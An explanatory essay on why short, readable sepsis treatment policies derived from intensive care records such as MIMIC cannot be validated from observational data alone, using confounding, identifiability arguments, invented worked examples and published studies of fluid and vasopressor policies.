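# Why a readable treatment policy can remain impossible to validate from observational data

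## Readable treatment policies and the question of whether they help patients

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each recorded patient state. It is readable if it is short and plain enough for a person to follow in full, such as a decision tree with a few branches. Researchers derive such policies from hospital records, often for intensive care, where doctors repeatedly adjust the same patient's treatment. Validating a policy means showing that using it improves outcomes over current care in a stated population. A doctor who reads a short tree can tell which treatment it recommends for each patient, but not whether more patients would survive under it.

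### Sepsis and its treatment

Much of this research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. The worst-affected patients go into septic shock, in which blood vessels widen, blood pressure falls and the organs get too little blood. About 35 to 40 per cent of them die, according to *The effects of vasopressor choice on renal outcomes in septic shock*, a review of randomised trials. Under the 2016 consensus criteria, which *Sepsis Definitions* summarises, patients with sepsis are in shock if, despite adequate fluids, they both need drugs to keep mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) at 65 mm Hg or more and have more than 2 mmol/L of lactate in their blood, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen.

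Doctors restore blood pressure mainly with intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues international guidelines, suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low. Norepinephrine is the first-choice vasopressor. If its dose keeps climbing, the panel suggests adding vasopressin, which acts on the vessels through a different mechanism.

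Both treatments can do harm. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* explains that only about half of patients respond to fluids, that too much fluid can injure patients, and that heavy use of norepinephrine can cause irregular heart rhythms. The guideline panel rated the certainty of its evidence as low for the initial fluid volume, very low for the step from fluids to vasopressors, and moderate for adding vasopressin. Practice also varies widely, according to Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. Limited evidence and varied practice make it tempting to look for a better rule in the records of past patients.

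### What an intensive care database holds

The records usually come from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a research database built from one Boston hospital's data. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which covers 94,458 stays in intensive care units (ICUs) by 65,366 patients between 2008 and 2022. It includes laboratory results, charted observations, fluids, drugs, procedures, and deaths up to a year after discharge.

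Doctors chose the treatments in the dataset for individual patients; no investigator assigned them. Johnson and colleagues warn that the data "reflect the idiosyncrasies of that practice". The main tables show what a patient received and when. A doctor's reasons, if recorded, are in free-text notes, which form a separate linked dataset.

Clinicians may never chart some of their reasons for treating a patient. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign advises them to recognise unstable shock by physical examination, including signs such as mottled skin and an ashen appearance, and says that these patients may need vasopressors immediately, alongside fluids. A doctor who follows this advice decides partly by how the patient looks. If she does not chart the patient's colour, the database will show an early vasopressor and perhaps a death, but not the visible sign of shock that connects them.

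### From records to a decision tree

To learn a policy, researchers first divide each stay into states, actions and outcomes. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* for 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, the earlier version of the database. They split up to 24 hours of each patient's care into four-hour steps. The state at each step summarises the patient's measurements and recent treatment. The action is one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The outcome is scored only at the end, as +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

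A year later, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used the same grid of 25 actions. It describes each state with 20 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment so far. The lowest dose level means none of the drug, and the other four divide the range of doses that patients received into quarters, so every dose in the top quarter counts as the same action. The coding leaves out anything that doesn't fit into the 20 variables and 25 actions, such as skin colour.

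Here, a policy is any rule that assigns an action to every state. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) defines it as a mapping from a person's characteristics to a treatment, and mentions simple decision trees as a form that emergency medical staff could apply in the field. The way the clinicians in the records chose treatments in each state is also a policy, called the behaviour policy. Nobody wrote it down, but researchers estimate it from the data.

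The following tree has three leaves. It is invented, to serve as an illustration, and is no guide to treatment. Every four hours, for an adult in septic shock who has already had fluids:

- if mean arterial pressure is 65 mm Hg or higher, leave the vasopressors as they are;
- if it is below 65 and the norepinephrine dose is below 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, raise the norepinephrine;
- if it is below 65 and the norepinephrine dose is 0.25 or higher, add vasopressin.

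Real trees can be almost as short. In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted a tree with four leaves to 2,415 MIMIC-IV patients who had just started norepinephrine. It splits first on the highest vasopressor dose of the previous six hours, then on age for patients below the cut-off and on blood pressure for those above it. Each leaf recommends norepinephrine alone, with vasopressin, or with epinephrine, another vasopressor. They present the tree as a summary of how their estimated effects vary between patients and say that it is not a clinical decision rule. They also trace the figure of 0.25, which the invented tree borrows, to the 2021 sepsis guidelines, whose panel took it from expert practice and not from randomised trials, so a threshold can be easy to read and still have very little evidence behind it.

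### Four questions about a tree

People who ask whether a readable policy is good may be asking one of four questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

A shallow tree can stand in for a larger model if it makes nearly the same choices. In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles trained neural networks to choose sepsis treatments and then distilled them, fitting shallow trees to imitate the networks' choices. The trees' fidelity, the share of cases in which tree and network recommend the same action, was at least 0.998. Reading such a tree is therefore very nearly the same as reading the network's policy, but fidelity does not measure whether that policy is good.

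To judge whether a policy is medically plausible, a specialist compares its rules with what is known about the drugs. The tree from Zhang and colleagues is hard to defend here because it assigns epinephrine to patients over 60 on lower doses. As they note, this conflicts with the drug's safety record, which includes heart attacks. A specialist would probably find the invented tree more plausible, since it stays close to the guidelines. But a good rationale is easy to produce, and Pei and colleagues, whose system uses a language model to propose treatments, caution that readers can mistake a fluent justification for evidence of benefit.

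Lan and colleagues report agreement with clinicians separately from a tree's fidelity to the network it copies. Their first network agreed with clinicians in 23 per cent of decisions, and a version trained to stay close to clinicians' choices agreed in 91 per cent. A tree that faithfully copied the first network would have reproduced its disagreements with clinicians. Matsson and colleagues' simplest policy goes furthest towards agreement, because it recommends whatever clinicians most often did in each state, but they say they cannot guarantee that it would outperform current practice. High agreement is reassuring if current practice is good, but it also limits how much a policy could improve on that practice.

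Validating a treatment policy means determining whether patients would do better under it. This question differs in kind from the other three because it depends on what would happen to patients if doctors treated them differently. Anyone with the model and the records can measure fidelity and agreement by counting matching actions, and plausibility can be judged by comparing the rules with existing knowledge.

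### The value of a policy

Statisticians make the last question exact with potential outcomes. Let Y be 1 if a patient survives to leave hospital and 0 if not. Write Y(a) for the outcome the patient would have under treatment a, and Y(π) for the outcome if every decision followed the policy π. The value of the policy is

V(π) = E[Y(π)],

where E stands for the average over a stated population. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) interprets this as the average outcome in a world where people follow the policy's recommendations. If V(π) is 0.70, then 70 of every 100 patients would survive in that world.

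Some policies choose treatments partly at random. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives the general formula for a policy's value when there is a single decision, V(π) = E[Σₐ π(a | X) Y(a)], where X is the patient's recorded data, π(a | X) is the probability that the policy assigns to treatment a, and Y(a) is the outcome under that treatment. A decision tree assigns probability 1 to the treatment it recommends and 0 to all others, so the sum reduces to the outcome under the recommended treatment. In sepsis care, Y(π) is the outcome after a doctor has followed the tree at every four-hour step.

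Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 58 on a norepinephrine dose of 0.30. The doctor raises the norepinephrine without adding vasopressin, and the patient dies. The invented tree would have added vasopressin. Whether the patient would have lived with it is a counterfactual outcome, which the database cannot contain because the patient did not receive that treatment. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, treat this as a problem of missing data. Researchers observe only one potential outcome for each patient, the one under the treatment received, so they generally cannot calculate a treatment's effect on an individual and instead aim to estimate its average effect in a population.

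Matsson and colleagues estimate the average outcome under current care simply by taking the mean of the recorded outcomes. The average under a new policy is harder to estimate, because the outcome under the tree is recorded only for patients whose doctors happened to do what the tree recommends at every step.

Comparing patients whose treatment matched the tree with those whose treatment did not fails to show whether the tree helps, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, a problem known as confounding by indication. Among the MIMIC-IV patients studied by Zhang and colleagues, 38.1 per cent of those on norepinephrine alone died in hospital, against 53.8 per cent of those who also received vasopressin early on. But the vasopressin group was already on more than twice the median dose of vasopressors at the start, and had more lactate in the blood. Once the analysis adjusted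 for 24 recorded characteristics, the gap of almost 16 percentage points fell to 1.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −7.8 to +5.5, so the data no longer showed a clear difference in either direction.

The adjustment can account only for what the records contain. *Angiotensin II, conventional vasopressor therapy, and mortality in shock*, a multicentre study that faced the same problem, notes that such methods depend on the variables the analysts choose to balance. A hidden confounder is something missing from the records that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. An unrecorded ashen face would be one if it led doctors to give vasopressin and also predicted death. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the patient's short-term course is a hidden confounder in their own data, since doctors tend to add vasopressin when someone is getting worse despite norepinephrine.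 Gottesman and colleagues observe that repeated decisions make the problem even harder, because each treatment changes the patient's condition before the next decision.

Randomisation prevents this problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which patients on high-dose norepinephrine also get vasopressin. Ashen patients then make up about the same share of each group, whether or not anyone charted their colour, and a difference in deaths too large to be due to chance is an effect of the drug. Each patient still has only one observed outcome, but a doctor's decision no longer determines which one, as it did in the hospital records. Hernán and Robins explain that the other outcomes are now missing by chance, so each group can stand in for the other.

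### The argument in premises

The claim that a readable policy can remain impossible to validate from observational data rests on four premises, each open to challenge.

1. Reading a policy shows which action it recommends in each state.
2. Benefit is a comparison of counterfactual outcomes: the value of the policy against the value of current care in the same population.
3. Records of care fix that comparison only under assumptions.
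4. The records cannot confirm those assumptions.

The first two are nearly definitions, though a critic of the first might reply that an experienced doctor sees more in a tree than a list of actions. The third is mathematical. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the records and the stated assumptions together allow it only one value. This does not depend on the number of records. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* lists the three usual assumptions that make a policy's value identifiable. Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a patient who received treatment a is Y(a). Overlap means that, for every kind of patient, doctors sometimes gave the treatment the policy recommends. Unconfoundedness means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how they would fare under each treatment, so there is no hidden confounder. Hernán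 and Robins call conditions of this kind "often heroic".

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which does not hold equally for all three assumptions. Analysts can look for gaps in overlap by checking whether similar patients ever received the treatment in question. Testing unconfoundedness, however, would require comparing patients with identical records: the outcome under treatment a for those who received it, and the outcome under a for those who did not. The second outcome is not observed, and Hernán and Robins conclude that the check is logically impossible. Adding variables or patients does not make it possible, because recorded data cannot show that nothing relevant went unrecorded.

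Doctors and epidemiologists may still have good grounds to believe the assumption in a particular case. They may know how a ward decides on vasopressin and be confident that the chart captures whatever matters, but that knowledge comes from outside the records. Validation is impossible only in the narrow sense that, without outside assumptions, no one can tell from these records whether the policy is excellent or is killing people.

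## What inspecting the rules can and cannot show

Reading a policy is one way to bring in knowledge from outside the records. A doctor reading a decision tree may spot a mistake that more data from the same hospitals would never reveal.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example of this kind. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate. Another consisted of readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

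Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they could tell that something was wrong with a rule that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that made these patients appear low-risk.

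Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients would have received the same extra care and the rule would have predicted their outcomes well. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later built an accurate model that adds up a separate risk curve for each variable. The asthma effect appeared again, but doctors could see it and delete it.

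Rudin (2019) makes a general argument from such cases in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be the model itself. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for tabular data whose columns have clear meanings, which includes most hospital data. The argument is strong for prediction, where anyone can compare two models by checking their predictions against what happened. A treatment policy can't be checked this way, because we don't know what would have happened to patients under treatments they didn't receive.

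### Copying a network into a tree

Many policies learned from hospital records are neural networks, which nobody can read directly. Lan and colleagues distilled Q-networks into shallow trees. A Q-network estimates the long-term score that would follow from each possible treatment in a given state, and the policy picks the treatment with the highest estimate. If a hospital used the tree itself instead of the network, that would answer Rudin's objection to explanations, because people could read the actual rules used to choose treatments.

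The trees' near-perfect fidelity and the networks' agreement with clinicians both measure only how often choices match, so swapping every death and survival in the test records would change neither figure. Outcomes did influence the networks during training, but neither figure measures whether the networks learned correctly from them.

Lan and colleagues raised agreement from 0.231 to 0.906 by penalising the network during training for departing from clinicians' choices, so the increase shows that the penalty worked. If both figures come from the same decisions, the networks trained with and without the penalty must recommend different treatments in at least 67 per cent of them (0.906 − 0.231 = 0.675). Lan and colleagues also report that the penalty did not reduce the policy's value, but they estimated that value from the records, with all the assumptions this requires.

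### Probing a policy with altered patients

Researchers can also examine a network without turning it into a tree, by changing its inputs and seeing how its recommendations change. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, did this with two networks trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT learned to predict clinicians' doses from the patient's measurements and earlier doses. HCT-RL was not given the earlier doses, and its training also favoured actions with a high estimated value.

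In their main test, they replaced the lactate value at every time step in real patients' records with a single chosen value and left everything else unchanged. They did this for 15 lactate levels, from low to extremely high, and computed the doses each network would recommend at each level. They expected treatment to intensify as lactate rose, since the sepsis guidelines use lactate to guide resuscitation. HCT-RL's recommended doses rose by about 10 per cent. MedDT's fell to about 15 per cent below their starting level at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the most extreme values.

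Ren and Liao describe this as a fall in vasopressor dose, but their measure combines fluids and vasopressors in one number, so either could explain the fall. Another of their tests looked at vasopressors alone. Among MIMIC-IV patients whose blood pressure was falling, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for the sicker ones, whose heart rate and lactate were also rising.

Ren and Liao propose comfort care as the explanation. When doctors and families decide that further treatment is futile, doctors stop the vasopressors and let the patient die. Such patients often have very high lactate. In the data, their last hours look like a decision to treat severe shock with lower doses, and Ren and Liao say that no label marks the change of goal. A network trained to imitate clinicians could then learn to reduce treatment for patients whom doctors would be trying to save. They call this toxic mimicry.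 As with asthma, the pattern is real but comes from a decision that is missing from the model's data.

Ren and Liao's proposed cause is plausible, but they did not test it by removing comfort-care patients, retraining MedDT and checking whether the fault disappeared. HCT-RL behaves better, but it differs from MedDT in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause either. Changing lactate alone may also produce combinations of measurements that hardly ever occur in real patients.

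Standard scores did not reveal the fault. MedDT imitated clinicians more closely than HCT-RL, and its estimated value was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. A team choosing between the two on these scores would have picked MedDT, which cut treatment as lactate rose. In a short tree, the same fault would probably be easy to see as a branch that lowers the dose when lactate is high.

Ren and Liao call their method a counterfactual audit, but only the inputs are counterfactual. Anyone with the network can compute what it would recommend if a patient's lactate were higher, but not whether that patient would survive. Ren and Liao say that passing the audit cannot certify better outcomes. The audit also depends on its designers' expectations. In one test, they add random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and count any change in the recommended doses as a fault, but some doctors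 might think that kidney function should affect how much fluid a patient gets.

### Proofs about a policy

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a program that calculates the exact probability of events within a mathematical model. The model was ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that other researchers had built from about 17,000 patient records in MIMIC-III. It groups patients' conditions into 716 states and gives, for each state s and each of 25 treatments a, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the patient will next be in state s′. Every path ends in survival or death.

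Once a policy π fixes the treatment in each state, the probability v(s) of surviving from state s follows from a set of equations,

v(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and v is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The program solves these equations. It can also find the best and worst results that any policy could achieve. In this model, no policy can bring survival above 87.51 per cent or below 63.3 per cent. Gross trained a neural network that reaches the maximum.

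The analysis also found that in 93.4 per cent of states, the input with the most influence on the network's choice was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose without relying much on the patient's condition. This shortcut works inside the model, where past doses and the patient's condition are correlated, but it could fail elsewhere. The survival figure, which was already perfect by the model's standard, did not reveal this reliance on the previous dose.

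The proof establishes only that 87.51 per cent of patients would survive under the policy if real patients moved between states with the probabilities in T. Those probabilities are estimated from patients whose doctors chose the treatment, and they may be different if everyone in the same state received it.

An invented example shows how a correct proof can lead to the wrong treatment. The model places 200 patients in the same state. Half of them look ashen, which the database does not record, and doctors give vasopressin mostly to those patients. In this example, the patient's colour is the only factor besides the recorded state that affects both the doctors' choice and survival.

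| | Ashen patients | Other patients | All patients in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given vasopressin | 40 of 80 survive | 18 of 20 survive | 58 of 100 survive |
| Not given vasopressin | 8 of 20 survive | 64 of 80 survive | 72 of 100 survive |

Vasopressin raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 40 to 50 per cent among ashen patients and from 80 to 90 per cent among the others. But a model built from these records contains only the last column, in which survival is 58 per cent with the drug and 72 per cent without it. A verification program would correctly prove that withholding vasopressin is the best policy in that model. If doctors followed that policy, 60 per cent of these patients would survive, compared with 70 per cent if everyone received the drug.

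Confounding is only one possible source of error. Gross notes that grouping patients into states loses clinical detail, and that practice may have changed since the records were collected between 2001 and 2012. The four-digit precision of 87.51 per cent is also misleading, because researchers estimated the underlying probabilities from a limited number of patients. The benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

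Some proofs avoid these problems because they concern only the policy's choices. For example, a program can check every state and confirm that a policy never recommends the maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is already high. This result holds even if the model is bad at predicting what happens to patients. But the program is only doing a more thorough version of what a person does when reading the rules, and its result can't show how the policy affects survival.

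### What clinicians' judgement measures

The AI Clinician, a sepsis system developed at Imperial College London, has received more expert scrutiny than most. It learned from the records of 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors, and its developers reported retrospective evidence that following it could improve survival. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) checked it for four hazards that clinical experts had defined. Two were undertreatment, such as giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, and two were overdoses.

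Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made one of these hazardous choices 21,489 times and the AI Clinician 20,079 times. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty for hazardous choices, which reduced its total to 18,929. This is useful because an engineer can find and reduce a specific kind of bad recommendation without knowing the policy's value. But they did not assess what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions. They also acknowledge that some of the clinicians' apparent mistakes may have been deliberate. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some patients receiving end-of-life care remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them.

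Imperial College London then planned two studies in working hospitals. In one, *AI Clinician XP1*, the system runs in "shadow mode" in two NHS trusts. It produces recommendations that the doctors on duty do not see, and researchers compare them with what those doctors did. This protects patients from an untested system and shows whether the software works with live hospital data. But whenever the system and the doctor disagree, the patient receives the doctor's treatment, so researchers still cannot observe what would have happened under the system's recommendation, just as with the old records.

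Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* tests the system at the bedside in four intensive care units, with a planned 64 participants. Doctors see its recommendations and say whether each dose seems appropriate, too high or too low, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers also record deaths, but they have no comparison group treated without the system. The study is registered as a feasibility test in preparation for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes, and the registry entry reports no results.

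In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) also tested how well doctors judge such advice, using 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. Each doctor saw six cases, four with safe advice and two with unsafe, and said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe doses and 29 per cent of the safe ones. Doctors are therefore fairly good at catching extreme doses, though they miss about one in six.

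The researchers wrote all the advice themselves and deliberately made the unsafe recommendations extreme, so the experiment does not show whether doctors could detect a moderate dose that does slightly more harm than good. Even before seeing any advice, doctors with identical information about a patient chose widely different doses. The researchers acknowledge the objection that sepsis has no agreed correct treatment against which to label advice safe or unsafe.

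Giving doctors reasons for a recommendation may not help them judge it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors for patients described on a screen. AI advice alone shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with doctors who saw no advice. Advice that also listed the patient characteristics behind the recommendation shifted them by 85. A complete tree explains much more than such a list, so it might still help doctors more.

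A protocol published in December 2025, *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, proposes a "Clinician Turing Test", in which clinicians try to tell a system's recommendations from those of real clinicians. The protocol notes that a team may need some sign that a system works before a hospital will agree to test it, and early in development there is usually none. Expert judgement is a sensible first filter because it is quick to collect and puts no patient at risk. But passing this test shows only that a system's recommendations resemble current practice.

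### Why inspection is better at rejecting rules than confirming them

In the asthma and lactate examples, inspection worked because medical knowledge contradicted the rule. When a rule fits what doctors know, inspection gives much weaker evidence, since harmful rules can be plausible too. Suppose, for illustration, that specialists would find 90 per cent of helpful rules and 60 per cent of harmful ones plausible. If a new rule is equally likely to help or harm, a verdict of "plausible" raises the chance that it helps from 50 to 60 per cent, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. A verdict of "implausible" lowers it to 20 per cent, because 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

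Plausibility is therefore some evidence for a rule, but it could come close to proof only if specialists recognised almost every harmful rule. A single clear conflict with well-established knowledge, however, can be enough to reject a rule. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) produces short recommendations for low blood pressure that clinicians can check for such conflicts before anyone uses them. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) shows clinicians where a learned policy is unexpectedly aggressive, so that researchers can correct the study's design.

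People can also be wrong to reject a rule after inspecting it. Some doctors in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues complained that the listed characteristics made no physiological sense. That may have been a fault in the system. But learning from large databases is appealing partly because it might reveal patterns doctors have missed, and a doctor who rejects everything unfamiliar would reject those patterns too.

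Inspecting a rule is least useful when experts disagree. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases, each with 14 to 16 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment. Without AI advice, the physicians between them chose an average of 7.7 different combinations per case. Doctors would have disagreed over almost any rule for these patients, with some defending it and others calling it a mistake.

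Sivaraman and colleagues had five sepsis experts rate every treatment option in advance. By those ratings, unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. Always following the AI system's single recommendation would have given 31.8 per cent, yet physicians who saw it reached 56.3 per cent, often by changing a poor recommendation into a similar but better one. The difference from unaided physicians was not statistically significant. The result suggests that doctors can improve on weak advice when they are free to adapt it, which is a reason to show it to them. But "better" here means closer to the panel's opinion, and the cases were written descriptions, so the study could not measure patient outcomes.

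A new policy could be most useful where clinicians disagree, but those are also the cases in which a reader has no settled knowledge to check it against. Zhang, Wang and colleagues deliberately look for situations in which clinicians make very different choices, and base their recommendations on those. Where doctors already agree, a policy that matches them changes little, and one that contradicts them will probably fail inspection.

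The invented tree from the previous section adds vasopressin when blood pressure is low and the norepinephrine dose has reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A second tree is identical except that it adds vasopressin at 0.15. A reader can see that the two trees differ only in how they treat patients with low blood pressure whose dose is at least 0.15 but below 0.25. A specialist could defend the earlier start as a way to avoid high doses of norepinephrine, or the later one as a way to spare patients a second drug they may not need. Both arguments make medical sense, but they don't show which tree would keep more of those patients alive.

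## Why different truths can produce identical records

When doctors disagree about a rule and both sides have a plausible argument, looking at what happened to past patients may not settle the matter, because a drug that saves lives can leave exactly the same records as one that causes deaths.

### One leaf, two worlds

Suppose one leaf of a decision tree recommends withholding a drug, and a database contains 1,000 patients who belong in that leaf, all with the same charted characteristics. Doctors gave the drug to 500 of them, and 200 (40 per cent) died. Of the 500 who did not receive it, 150 (30 per cent) died. Overall mortality under the care these patients actually received was 35 per cent.

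In World A, there is no hidden confounder. Among patients with these charts, the doctors' choices did not depend on how ill each patient was, so the death rate in each group is the rate all 1,000 patients would have had under that group's treatment. Mortality would be 40 per cent if everyone received the drug and 30 per cent if nobody did. The leaf's recommendation is correct, and a hospital that followed it would prevent 50 deaths per 1,000 patients compared with current care.

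In World B, half the patients had a visible sign of severe illness that nobody charted. Doctors gave the drug mostly to these patients. Nothing else that influenced the doctors' choices was related to the patients' chances.

| World B | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 190 of 400 died (47.5%) | 70 of 100 died (70%) |
| Sign absent | 10 of 100 died (10%) | 80 of 400 died (20%) |
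| All patients in the leaf | 200 of 500 died (40%) | 150 of 500 died (30%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both rows. If everyone received it, half the patients would face a 47.5 per cent risk of death and half a 10 per cent risk, for an average of 28.75 per cent. If nobody received it, those risks would be 70 and 20 per cent, for an average of 45 per cent. A hospital that followed the leaf would cause 100 more deaths per 1,000 patients than current care.

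The database contains only the bottom row, which is the same in both worlds. The example of the ashen patients in the previous section showed that an uncharted sign can mislead an analyst, and Worlds A and B show that the analyst may have no way to detect this from the records. The sign in World B is a strong confounder, since doctors treated 80 per cent of patients with it and 20 per cent of those without it. A later section discusses how strong a confounder must be to change a conclusion.

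### Why more data or a better method does not help

More records would not solve this problem, because they reduce only the error due to chance. In the leaf, mortality is 10 percentage points higher with the drug, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 16. With 100 times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 9.4 and 10.6. It would narrow around the true effect in World A, but in World B the drug lowers mortality by 16.25 points, so the extra records would only make the analyst more confident of a wrong answer.

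Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that make repeated decisions, assuming a limit on how strongly hidden factors could influence treatment. They proved that as the amount of confounded data grows, their estimates converge on the range of values allowed by the data and this limit, rather than on the policy's actual value.

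A better algorithm has the same problem. Worlds A and B produce identical data, so any algorithm recommends withholding the drug with the same probability, p, in both. It is wrong with probability 1 − p in World A and p in World B. These probabilities add up to 1, so no algorithm can be right more than half the time in both worlds.

Some methods can estimate treatment effects despite hidden confounders. Zhu and Zhou (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Continuous-Time Dynamic Treatments with Unmeasured Confounders*, developed one to study whether infusions of oxytocin, a drug used in childbirth, affect bleeding afterwards. They add a probability model of the hidden confounders and assume that these and the recorded history together account for any link between the doctors' dose changes and how patients would have fared anyway. The method may work well if this assumption holds, but it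 depends on information that comes from the model rather than the records.

Making the tree shorter or longer doesn't reveal who had the sign either, because a tree can only divide patients by what someone charted. A reader can follow the instruction to withhold the drug equally well in both worlds.

Testing the policy on another hospital's records is a stricter check, but the misleading pattern will appear again if doctors there notice the same sign and respond to it in the same way. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) examined a similar check, in which researchers compare outcomes for patients whose records look alike at different hospitals to find out whether the same biology is at work. They proved that neither matching nor differing outcomes establish whether the biology is the same. In one example, outcomes differ by 9.6 percentage points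 between hospitals where the biology is identical. This can happen because the hospitals treat different mixes of patients and the records capture only part of each patient's condition.

### The general result

Worlds A and B are an example of a failure of identifiability. Let P_M be the distribution of records that a world M produces, and V_M(π) the value of the policy π in that world. The value is identifiable if, for every two worlds M and N that satisfy the stated assumptions,

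P_M = P_N implies V_M(π) = V_N(π).

Worlds A and B produce the same records, but the value of the leaf's recommendation differs between them. This one pair is enough to show that the value cannot be identified from the records unless an assumption rules out one of the worlds.

This difficulty extends beyond these numbers. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) divides questions into three levels: associations in data, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened to the same individuals. We generally cannot answer a question at one level using only data from a lower one. For example, a shop owner cannot tell from sales data alone what would happen if she doubled a price, because customers would react to the change. A policy's value is an average outcome under an intervention, so it belongs to the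 second level. Researchers can measure it in an experiment, but not from records of ordinary care alone.

In 2022, Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this holds for almost all causal models, according to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). "Almost all" here means that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a matching result for the step from experiments to individual counterfactuals. They also showed that statistics cannot verify any assumption strong enough to allow that step in general.

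The leaf shows why the same is true of hospital records. The records fit World B perfectly, so they cannot rule it out, which they would have to do to confirm that there is no hidden confounder.

A doctor's knowledge of the ward may still be a good reason to prefer World A, but it comes from outside the records.

### Three conditions that identify a policy's value

A sepsis policy sets treatment every few hours, so the three assumptions from the first section (consistency, overlap and unconfoundedness) have to hold at every decision. If they do, the policy's value can be identified. Let Hₜ be everything recorded up to decision t, including earlier treatments, and let Aₜ be the treatment the patient received at that decision.

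Consistency, which links each recorded outcome to the treatments the patient received, can fail when one label covers several treatments. The sepsis studies described earlier grouped all doses in the top quarter into one category. The recorded outcomes for that category depend on which high doses the doctors chose, and a hospital that adopted the policy might choose different ones.

Overlap must now hold for every history the policy can lead to. This means that the behaviour policy, π_b, must have π_b(a | h) above zero wherever π(a | h) is. Analysts evaluating one fixed policy need overlap only for the treatments it recommends, but Alvarez and Ferrando (2026) point out in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that those searching for the best policy need it for every treatment they compare. If no patient with a given history received a treatment, the records are consistent with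 any outcome of that treatment for such patients.

Analysts can check overlap only for charted characteristics, and even then few patients may match a policy through a long series of decisions. If the doctors in World B had given the drug to every patient with the sign, the records would still show both treated and untreated patients in the leaf, but there would be no data on what happens to patients with the sign who go without the drug.

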